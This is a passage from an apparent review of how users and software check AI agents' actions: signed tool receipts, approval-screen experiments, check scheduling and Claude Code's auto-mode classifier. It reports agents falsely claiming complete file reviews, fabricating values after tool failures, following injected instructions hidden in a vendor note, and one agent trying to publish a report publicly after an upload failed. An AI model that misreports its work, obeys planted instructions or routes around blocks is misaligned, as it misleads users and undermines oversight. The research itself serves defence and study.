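A related system raised false alarms much more often on live agents than on prepared text. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's claims about its actions, such as changing a file, against signed records of its tool calls. On a benchmark of 250 replies, it wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable ones. Maxwell then ran 60 exchanges in which agents used real tools, some of which were set up to fail. The software caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones (38%). With only 34 sound replies, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about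 24% to 55%.

Seven of those 13 false alarms came from sentences in which the agent had correctly reported that an action failed. The other six came from tools whose names the software did not recognise. Maxwell accepts a high rate of false alarms because the software sends a flagged reply back to the model for another attempt, which does less harm than a missed error. The same rate would be harder to justify for a label that users see.

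### Who signs the record

Basu's receipts protect users from the model's mistakes, but users still have to trust whoever runs the agent. If the company behind an email assistant wanted to hide a leak, it could change the runtime and sign false receipts with its own key.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should sign instead. When an agent sends an email, for example, the email provider would sign a record of the request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and add it to a public log that nobody can alter without detection. The owner could collect the records without asking the company that runs the agent. Anyone can check the signatures with the provider's public key, but only the provider can create them.

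Maxwell's design lies between these two. A separate program passes messages between the agent and its tools and signs them. The agent never has the signing key, but the user has to trust the computer that runs the program.

| Design | Who signs | Whom the user has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | The runtime | The company or person running the agent, and the tools | The operator signs a false record |
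| Maxwell | A separate program between agent and tools | Whoever controls that computer, and the tools | The agent uses a route that bypasses the program |
| Figuera | The service that receives the request | The service, and the registry that lists its public key | The service does not sign, or helps the operator to lie |

None of these designs can reveal that a tool or service is giving false information about itself. Maxwell notes that a malicious server can falsely report success and still produce a validly signed receipt.

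Basu's design may be enough to catch the model's everyday mistakes, because the operator usually has no reason to falsify a count of emails. In a dispute with the operator, a record is of little use as evidence unless someone else signed it. But Figuera's approach requires every service the agent uses to cooperate, and the paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Signing takes less than half a millisecond, so the obstacle is that services gain little from it.

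Missing receipts are a problem even when signers are honest. If an agent leaks a file through a website that does not issue receipts, the owner will have no record of the leak. A log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests storing receipts in several independent logs to make withholding them harder.

A signature also commits the signer to a statement without making it true. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops handle AI agents that buy things, makes this distinction for signed offers from shops. The shop cannot later deny having promised a refund, but the signature does not show that it will pay one. Similarly, the receipts in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) authenticate the receiver's statement that it admitted a particular message.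 An employee who finds such a receipt still does not know whether anyone at the other organisation read the message.

### No test with users

No published study appears to have tested whether people open or understand signed tool receipts. Basu, Figuera and Maxwell tested their software without users. The standards are also unsettled. The technical proposal *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) describes substantial parallel work on signed records, so users may see different formats in different products.

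The closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, used live web pages. But its participants checked pages they could read rather than signed records, and eight of the 14 said they did not use agents.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of software practitioners said they checked an agent's logs or stated reasoning, and 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Some professionals may therefore want better records. But people overstate how often they check, and a plain-language log is easier to read than a list of hashes.

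*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts", which record facts such as which model answered and whether it used the web. The paper argues that people often resist these details on routine tasks, like asking for a recipe. It therefore recommends showing only the facts that affect the answer and keeping the rest available on request. The paper does not test this argument, but the argument fits the evidence that people rarely open citations.

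Since software does the comparison in Basu's design, most users would see only the label. That saves effort, but their safety then depends on how they interpret a label such as "Fully Verified". *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers some evidence from a university course in which an expert had checked AI-written study materials. Students' accounts suggested that they relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials themselves. This was reasonable, because they knew the expert from tutorials. The paper warns that the label could stay in place after the checks had become careless, for example because there was too much new material to review in the time available.

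A useful experiment would randomly assign people to see answers with or without receipt labels. Some answers labeled "Fully Verified" would be wrong for reasons that receipts cannot reveal, such as a search of the wrong mailbox. Researchers could measure whether the labels help people reject false claims and whether they also make people accept errors they would otherwise have noticed.

### A signal that answers a different question

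Even when every backend control works as designed, the screen can mislead the user. The signal may be about something other than what she wants to know, the screen may show the agent's account instead of the recorded event, or the controls may permit each step of a task whose overall result she has forbidden.

The browser padlock is the best-documented example of an accurate signal that people misunderstood. It meant that the connection between the browser and the website was encrypted, so others on the network could not read or change the data. Users often took it to mean that the website itself could be trusted, but a criminal can run a fake bank with an encrypted connection.

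Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the browser's padlock meant and let them choose several answers. 70% chose a secure connection, but 74% chose a secure website and 51% thought it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% chose the secure connection alone.

Users were probably less confused than the 11% suggests, because some people may use "secure website" and "secure connection" to mean the same thing. Still, believing it is safe to enter data is a serious mistake on a phishing site. In a separate survey that researchers described for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63% of 463 people said they knew or thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning.

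The misunderstanding also affected what people said they would do. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed them pictures of the same unfamiliar online shop and randomly varied the icon next to its address. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with a neutral settings icon and 50% with no icon. Real shoppers would probably be less attentive, as the customers in the 2007 online banking study were when the padlock disappeared.

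More precise wording did not solve the problem. Clicking the icon opens a panel with a message that the connection is secure. After the researchers showed participants this panel, the share willing to continue rose from 21% to 78% among those who had noticed the settings icon in place of the padlock, even though the panel contained no information about whether the shop was honest. Renaming "Fully Verified" to something like "matches the tool record" would make the label more accurate, but this result gives some reason to doubt that users would draw the right conclusion from it.

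In May 2023, the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Google would replace Chrome's padlock icon. According to the passages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Chrome HTTPS Lock Icon Is Going Away*, encrypted connections were once rare, so the padlock pointed out real extra protection. By 2023 they were normal, and nearly all phishing sites had them too, so the padlock did not help users tell honest websites from dishonest ones.

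Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but the redesign had little success. It chose the settings icon for Chrome 117, scheduled for September 2023, partly because the icon does not suggest that a site is trustworthy. Chrome kept its warnings about insecure connections, which were the exception, but would no longer reassure people about secure ones.

Signed records for photos and videos carry a similar risk. Under an industry standard called C2PA, "content credentials" can describe who or what made a picture and whether anyone has edited it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard was not designed to determine whether content is authentic, although some of its promoters have suggested otherwise. Software can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file, but it does not check the other parts.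 A viewer who sees a valid credential may still conclude that the picture shows a real event. Readers make the same kind of mistake when they treat a working link as proof that the page supports the claim.

### The agent's account in place of the record

Many interfaces show the agent's closing report most prominently and either put the record of its actions behind a link or don't show it. The user may then read a false report even though the system recorded every action correctly.

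Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when no one plants errors in the answers. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to process, and the instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared the reports with the recorded tool calls, counting a file as reviewed if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file.

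Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that it had missed files. For every model, the report was misleading in more than half of the incomplete runs.

These false reports could hide problems. The researchers had put defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. A user who read only the report would have had little reason to look for the missed defects.

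The rates do not apply to all work by agents. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. A language model also judged whether each report was misleading, and failing to mention a gap is less clearly misleading than making a false claim. But the explicit false claims alone are common enough to show that the closing report is a poor substitute for the record.

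Receipts alone would not expose this problem. Each file the agent opened would have a genuine receipt, and the files it skipped would have none. To catch a false claim of a complete review, the software would have to compare the receipts with a full list of the files the agent was supposed to review.

An interface can also display a true record that makes a false answer look sound. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models tools that ran but returned nothing useful. For example, a request for an account balance might return the status "ok" and the meaningless value "#Zx!!". A green tick next to "balance lookup completed" would be correct, even though the system had not found the balance.

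The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and relatively small model. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave a value that the tool's output did not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist. The result depended mainly on whether the tool reported the failure. When the tool returned an error, the model never misled the user under the main instructions. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the requested value, the model misled the user in 45.3% of cases.

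A receipt check would catch only some of these answers. It would flag an invented balance of $4,182.30, which would not match the recorded output, but not a balance of "#Zx!!" copied from that output. Sethi and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no attention from the user. They added a sentence requiring the model to declare whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, which cut misleading responses from 14.1% to 0.87%.

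### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Access rules and permission prompts usually apply to one action at a time, but a user's instructions often concern the result. Suppose a user tells her assistant to keep a medical appointment private from her colleagues. The assistant is allowed to read her email and add events to the team's calendar. It reads the hospital's confirmation and adds the appointment, with its title, to the team's calendar. Both actions are permitted and both receipts are genuine, but her colleagues can now see the appointment. Similarly, an agent could pay a forged invoice through a series of permitted steps.

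*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such a combination, and that a full log reveals it only to someone willing to reconstruct what happened. Hashes would not help her much either, because the assistant rewrote the hospital's message as a calendar entry. The email and the entry therefore have different hashes, and nothing in the two receipts connects them. To show the connection, software has to track which information each action uses and where that information goes next.

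## Which designs help people check better?

An approval screen could show the user that connection before she decides. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests such a screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent copied into it earlier.

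### Showing the consequence of an action

The ledger depends on software that records every tool call and tracks the sources of every file the agent writes. When the agent reads the raw rows and then writes report.csv, the software lists the rows as sources for that file and any later copies. It lists everything the agent read for that step, even material that may not have ended up in the file, so it is more likely to list too many sources than too few.

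The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction. It takes the tool, file and recipient from the record rather than from the agent's description. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect: the agent is about to send the approved auditor an attachment that comes from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so she still has to compare the effect with her restriction.

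The researchers compared the ledger with three other interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: a short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
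| Exact action: also shows the tool's inputs | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log: adds the user's restriction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger: the facts in the full log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the ledger approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as people with the plain prompt, but took about twice as long. The difference in approvals is too large to be explained by chance. Most of the difference came from giving people more facts, since the full log alone cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 points.

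It is less clear that arranging the facts around the consequence helps. The ledger and the full log contained the same information, and people approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for task type, task length and differences between people, the estimated drop is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. The saving of about five seconds per decision is a little more certain, though its interval almost reaches zero.

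Comprehension scores rose from 57% with the plain prompt to 77% with the log and 82% with the ledger. People's confidence also matched their results better, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The scores were 0.210 with the plain prompt, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. These results are more encouraging than those for the redesigned Magentic-UI log, which helped people find errors faster but left them more confident when they missed one. However, the Brier score also improves when people make more correct decisions, so it does not show that the ledger made people better at recognising their own mistakes.

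The ledger did not help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others. The experiment also used only correct consequence statements. If the tracking software misses a source, the statement will leave it out, and the user may trust the statement more than she would have trusted a log.

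### When one action in a thousand is harmful

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, but a real agent might propose a harmful action once in a thousand. The table applies the experiment's rates to 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful. The times are based on the median decision time, taken as typical.

| Interface | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions refused | Time spent deciding |
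|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.45 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact action | 0.57 | 100 | 6.5 hours |
| Full log | 0.68 | 125 | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 0.76 | 142 | 9.2 hours |

For every thousand actions, switching from the plain prompt to the ledger stops 0.31 more harmful actions, or roughly one per 3,200 actions. It also causes 58 more refusals of good actions and takes 4.7 more hours, which cost about $68 at Herley's $14.50 an hour. The ledger is therefore worth the time if a harmful action costs more than about $220 on average, before counting the trouble caused by the extra refusals. A leaked set of invoices could easily cost that much, but most mistakes with a lunch invitation would not.

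A refusal is no better a sign of a harmful request with the ledger than with the plain prompt. With either design, people were about five times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a good one, so about one refusal in 187 would stop a harmful action and the rest would block something the user wanted. The ledger does make approvals more reliable, because fewer harmful actions get through.

These figures probably overstate how many harmful actions people would stop. On average, half the requests participants saw were harmful, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The session also lasted only about 20 minutes, so participants had little time to get used to the requests. But less suspicious people would also refuse fewer good actions, so 142 is probably too high as well.

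Software could reduce the number of requests that reach the user. In a separate test without participants, the researchers used the tracking software as a gate that blocked any action it classified as forbidden or could not classify. They ran it with two small open-weight models as the agents. The number of malicious runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks with the gate, down from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

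In another test on prepared cases, the software flagged 94% of violations and 6% of good actions, including cases it could not classify. If it passed only flagged actions to the user, she would see about 59 of every 1,000. At the ledger's rates, she would stop 0.71 harmful actions and refuse eight good ones, in about half an hour instead of nine hours. This assumes that she judges flagged requests as well as the participants judged theirs, and that the software receives a complete record of what the agent does. The share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86% to 64% when the researchers gave it only part of the record, and to 75% under attacks adapted to the software.

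### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Besides changing what people see, as the ledger does, a design can change when they see it. Doctors guard against hasty diagnoses with checklists and short pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but in a quarter of the photos it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

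Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Under the three forcing designs, others had to choose before seeing it and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers analysed these designs mainly as one group, and later tests found no reliable differences between them. The results below are for the whole group, so they do not show the separate effect of deciding first.

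When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With a forcing design, people followed the AI 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who had no AI were right 49% of the time on the same photos, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice.

Across all photos, people found the right ingredient about equally often with a forcing design (57%) and without one (56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered success from about 72% to 67% on photos where the AI was right. This drop, which may be due to chance, corresponds to users refusing good actions. Buçinca and colleagues did not report decision times or confidence in individual answers. They found that people caught the AI's errors most often with the designs they liked and trusted least,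 so a company that chose designs by user ratings might drop the ones that worked.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding mental work, but their evidence for this is mixed. On photos where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who scored high on this trait, and from 9% to 26% among people who scored low. The groups differed more on a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, but few people in either group managed that.

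An email agent could use the same idea by asking the user who should receive the invoices before it shows its draft. She would then notice more easily if the draft had a different recipient. But she would not notice report.csv, because the recipient is correct. Answering a question before each of several hundred commands would also take more time than most people would accept.

### A later comparison of three designs

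Nobody appears to have directly replicated the meal experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest later test, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), used real advice from the language model GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in jars shown in two photos. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

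All participants, including the comparison group, answered alone, saw the advice and then answered again. On the logic questions, the comparison group still adopted 56% of the wrong advice that disagreed with their own answers. Deciding first therefore left a lot of overreliance, but the experiment cannot show how much deciding first helped because no group saw the advice from the start.

The other groups saw the same advice with one of three changes:

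- **Disclaimer:** a sentence after every answer told people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** colours marked the words the model had been least sure of when it wrote them.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice gave the reasoning but left people to draw the conclusion.

The table shows how often people switched to advice on the logic questions that disagreed with their first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
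|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers cut reliance on wrong advice by almost 20 points. They also seem to have made people reject correct advice more often, although this could be due to chance. The disclaimer did best on the paper's main measure, the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 with unchanged advice.

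The disclaimer's success is surprising, given how little standing notices helped in other experiments, and the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports 36 comparisons with the unchanged advice, and one or two would probably appear statistically significant even if none of the designs had any effect. The disclaimer's result narrowly passed the usual threshold (*p* = .04). The disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio for the jars, and none of the three designs measurably improved people's final accuracy on either task.

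In the jar task, the implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed 57% of the bad advice, compared with 85% when they saw the finished number. But they also followed only 67% of the good advice, compared with 91%. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the comparison group did. Many people apparently kept their own estimate rather than do the sum, so they could avoid bad advice without recognising that it was bad. Highlighting also took extra time, while the disclaimer took very little.

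People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made the right decision about the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones. With the disclaimer, it rose less after people followed wrong advice than after they followed right advice, as a designer would want, but Bo and colleagues did not find this pattern for the jars.

### Making errors cheaper to find

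Forcing people to think makes careless acceptance harder. A designer can instead make checking easier, which lowers *c* in the rule for when a check is worth making. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

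Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line. In the smallest mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit, probably because they could solve the maze themselves just as easily. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. It also seems to have improved their overall accuracy, which suggests they were not simply rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong.

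An explanation that took effort to use did not help. Some participants saw the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), and they accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. The list, like the full log of an agent's actions, contained all the information needed to find the error. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents.

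In the final study, 76 people chose between solving mazes with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an added explanation for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted route than for written directions. People valued an explanation more when it saved them more work, as the cost rule predicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant and did not test whether better explanations made people overconfident.

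Nobody accepted a wrong exit in the version where the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people used this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of acceptance could still be several per cent. More importantly, software has to detect the illegal move before it can change the colour, and a product that can detect it could reject the route itself. The result shows that people act on errors that software has found and displayed clearly, much as they act on a good phishing warning. It is weaker evidence of how people handle errors that software cannot find.

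These experiments date from before agents were common, and they too appear to have no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The comparison between the ledger and the full log tests a similar idea on agents' actions, because the ledger connects the events for the user. Its result points in the same direction but is much less certain. The highlighted routes always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong. Real explanations are less dependable, and an agent's own account of its work may hide the error.

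### Telling people where the system fails

Checking also takes less effort if the user knows which items to check. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short notes about the kinds of cases where an AI performed badly. For example, people might read that the AI was right only 20% of the time for this type of item. The 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds.

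Each person judged 30 items, working alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and notes on the ten items from its weak areas. The AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items, but on 40% of the items in one weak area and 20% in the other.

People with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The estimated gains were 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds, though the interval for birds started at about zero. Accuracy did not improve for satellite images, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. People with notes were not reliably more accurate overall than people with the AI alone in any of the tasks. This second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to add notes to its product.

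The notes helped most clearly when people had to tell apart two kinds of woodpecker. People could do this unaided, but did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers. With the notes, they did about as well as people without the AI. Where the AI was weak at spotting fake reviews, the notes did not help. People learned that the AI was probably wrong but still could not tell which reviews were fake. Notes like these can make users doubt an answer, but users also need some way to find the right one.

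Cabrera and colleagues found no sign that the notes made people reject good answers elsewhere. If anything, people relied more on the AI for items without a note. That was sensible in this experiment because the AI was reliable on those items, but it could backfire in a security setting. A new kind of attack would arrive without a note, and users might take the missing note as reassurance. The notes did not measurably change people's trust in the AI. The researchers could not use their timing data because many participants took breaks or did other things during the task.

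A useful note about an email agent might say that the agent often misses instructions about attachments. A company can write such a note only if it has tested the agent well enough to know this, and it has to update the note when the model changes. The notes in this experiment also gave exact error rates, which the researchers had set themselves. A real company's estimates would be less accurate.

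### Involving users in the plan

Users can also guide an agent before it takes a wrong action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan of numbered steps, then carried them out one at a time. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

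People who took part could improve the result by repairing imperfect plans and correcting mistakes during execution. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But in some tasks people made the plan worse, an error similar to refusing a good action. This makes figures such as the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject harder to interpret, because a user who rejects a plan may not improve it.

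Taking part did not make people's trust better match whether the agent's results were correct. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. A plan for the invoice task might be "collect invoices, prepare report, send to auditor", which looks right whether the report contains totals or raw rows. Taking part also increased mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence would be useful if people felt it mainly when the results were wrong, but their failure to adjust their trust suggests that they did not.

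He et al. conclude that designers should fit the user's involvement to the task and the person instead of using one fixed mode. This advice is reasonable, but designers still have to work out when a user's help is worth the effort.

### Choosing when to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) offer a method for deciding when people should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, by which point an early mistake could have spoiled everything after it. The agents' most common error was listing a different action from the one on the screen. One agent's log showed a click on July 4th as the start date of a trip, while the screenshot showed July 9th.

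When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + *P*(no error) × *R*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*t*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *t*<sub>correct</sub> + *t*<sub>redo</sub> + *R*(*m* − 1)].

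The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once everything up to step *k* is correct. If each step has the same chance *q* of being right, the first error comes at step *m* with probability *q*<sup>*m*−*i*−1</sup>(1 − *q*). Software works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

Suppose a task has 12 steps of ten seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. With a single check at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a check after step 4, it redoes only three, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 12 instead, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier check saves no time.

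An experiment in which 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game showed the same pattern. With the model's schedule, a task took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took when people checked only at the end. The schedule saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but when the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Each check took 38% less time than a check of the whole task, because people had fewer steps to review.

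Most participants (81%) preferred the model's schedule, and 83% agreed that checks along the way helped prevent harmful errors, but these are opinions. Zhou and colleagues compared how long participants took. They did not compare how many errors participants missed or how many good steps they rejected, and did not measure confidence in each decision.

The time saved also depends on errors being frequent. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error. For the image task, the model used a per-step accuracy of 91%, which means only about a third of 12-step tasks would be error-free. At 99% accuracy, 89% would be error-free, and the same checks would usually interrupt the user when there was no error to find. The model can schedule fewer checks in that case, but each check then finds an error less often, and people are likely to pay less attention to it.

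For security, the formula's main problem is that it counts only time. It treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the work, but the agent cannot take back a file that the auditor has already opened. Zhou and colleagues propose adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. In the invoice task, the agent would then have to stop for a check before sending report.csv, however reliable it had been until then.

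## Which checks should be left to the user, and who answers when they fail?

Requiring a check before the agent sends report.csv determines when the agent must stop. Somebody still has to decide whether a person or software does the check, and who bears the loss if the check fails.

### Three views of the user's job

On one view, the user is a necessary last line of defence. The best argument for this is that when an attack uses permitted tools, as the planted resignation letter did, and the other safeguards miss it, only the user can stop it. After the HAT-Lab experiment, Li and colleagues proposed interrupting users with warnings and having them practise on simulated attacks, to make them better at this last check. In a review of 59 papers and 21 working systems, cited by Salerno and colleagues, Wang and others argue that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact.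 But even where the user's check is necessary, it may be a weak defence, as it was for most HAT-Lab participants.

Anthropic argues that an automated check should handle routine approvals. The argument requires only that the check do better than a typical user, and Anthropic's tester study supports this for obviously dangerous commands. Constant prompts can also leave people with no protection by driving them to bypass permission checks altogether. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because prompts were pushing its engineers to do this.

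Others want people to keep the decisions that depend on their own intentions. Software can detect a command that wipes a disk, but it can't determine whether a family wants guest passes to an aquarium, or whether the auditor may see the raw invoices, unless somebody tells it. People's criteria can also change once they see a result. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies noticed an error in a list of recipes and accepted the list anyway. Salerno and colleagues found that the practitioners they studied were wary of requests that did not fit the task, and recommend that tools separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do.

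However, users do not always make these decisions well. Salerno and colleagues cite another result from Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, in which some participants wrote their own rules in advance. They set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already working. Their rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than either asking participants to approve each action or leaving the decision to a model, and people explicitly approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked.

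The three views conflict mainly over actions that are harmful only because they go against what the user wanted. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Code's automated check made far fewer mistakes once the request spelled out the user's limits. This suggests a compromise in which the user states her limits once, while she is thinking about the task, and software applies them to every action. She would still have to catch any harmful actions she had not thought to forbid.

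### How Claude Code's auto mode divides the work

Auto mode, the setting that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, puts each proposed action through a fixed series of steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A rule that forbids an action always blocks it, and a narrow allow-rule, such as one for a single test command, usually approves it.
2. It approves most file reading, and most edits inside the project folder, without further review.
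3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job, or asks the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes tool results, such as web pages and files, from the classifier's input so that an attacker's hidden text cannot reach it directly. Separate software scans those results and warns the agent if they seem to contain a prompt injection. Removing the results probably also weakens the classifier, which may have as little information as the user about what a setup script will do if it never sees the file's contents.

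| Proposed action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Edit an ordinary file in the project folder | Claude Code approves it without review |
| Install a package the project already lists | The classifier normally allows it |
| Change a live system, delete files that existed before the session, or merge code that no person has approved | The classifier blocks it by default, though a specific instruction from the user can lift many such blocks |
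| Send code or passwords to an outside address | The classifier should never approve it; the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself |

Anthropic sets a high standard for letting a user lift a block on an agent's action. To allow a "force push", which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch (line of work) it will overwrite. Saying only "you can force-push" does not lift the block. Even when she names the branch, her permission normally covers only that one action.

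A restriction in the conversation, such as "don't push", also counts, but it is less secure than a written rule because the classifier looks for it in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long session. Zhong and colleagues found that lost instructions contributed to 28 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

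After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action. If nobody is available to answer, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with other work.

Prompts that appear only after repeated blocks probably deserve more attention than ordinary ones, but users could learn to approve them by reflex too. Anthropic writes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these prompts may concern harmless actions.

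Anthropic reports that an agent in its own offices failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the employee for a decision. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode's classifier can allow a risky action when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it lacks information about the user's systems, and it sometimes blocks harmless actions.

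Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand. This works only if users can recognise such changes, which is easier for a programmer than for most people. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the advice now has to work for people who have never used a command line.

### Sandboxes and changes that can be undone

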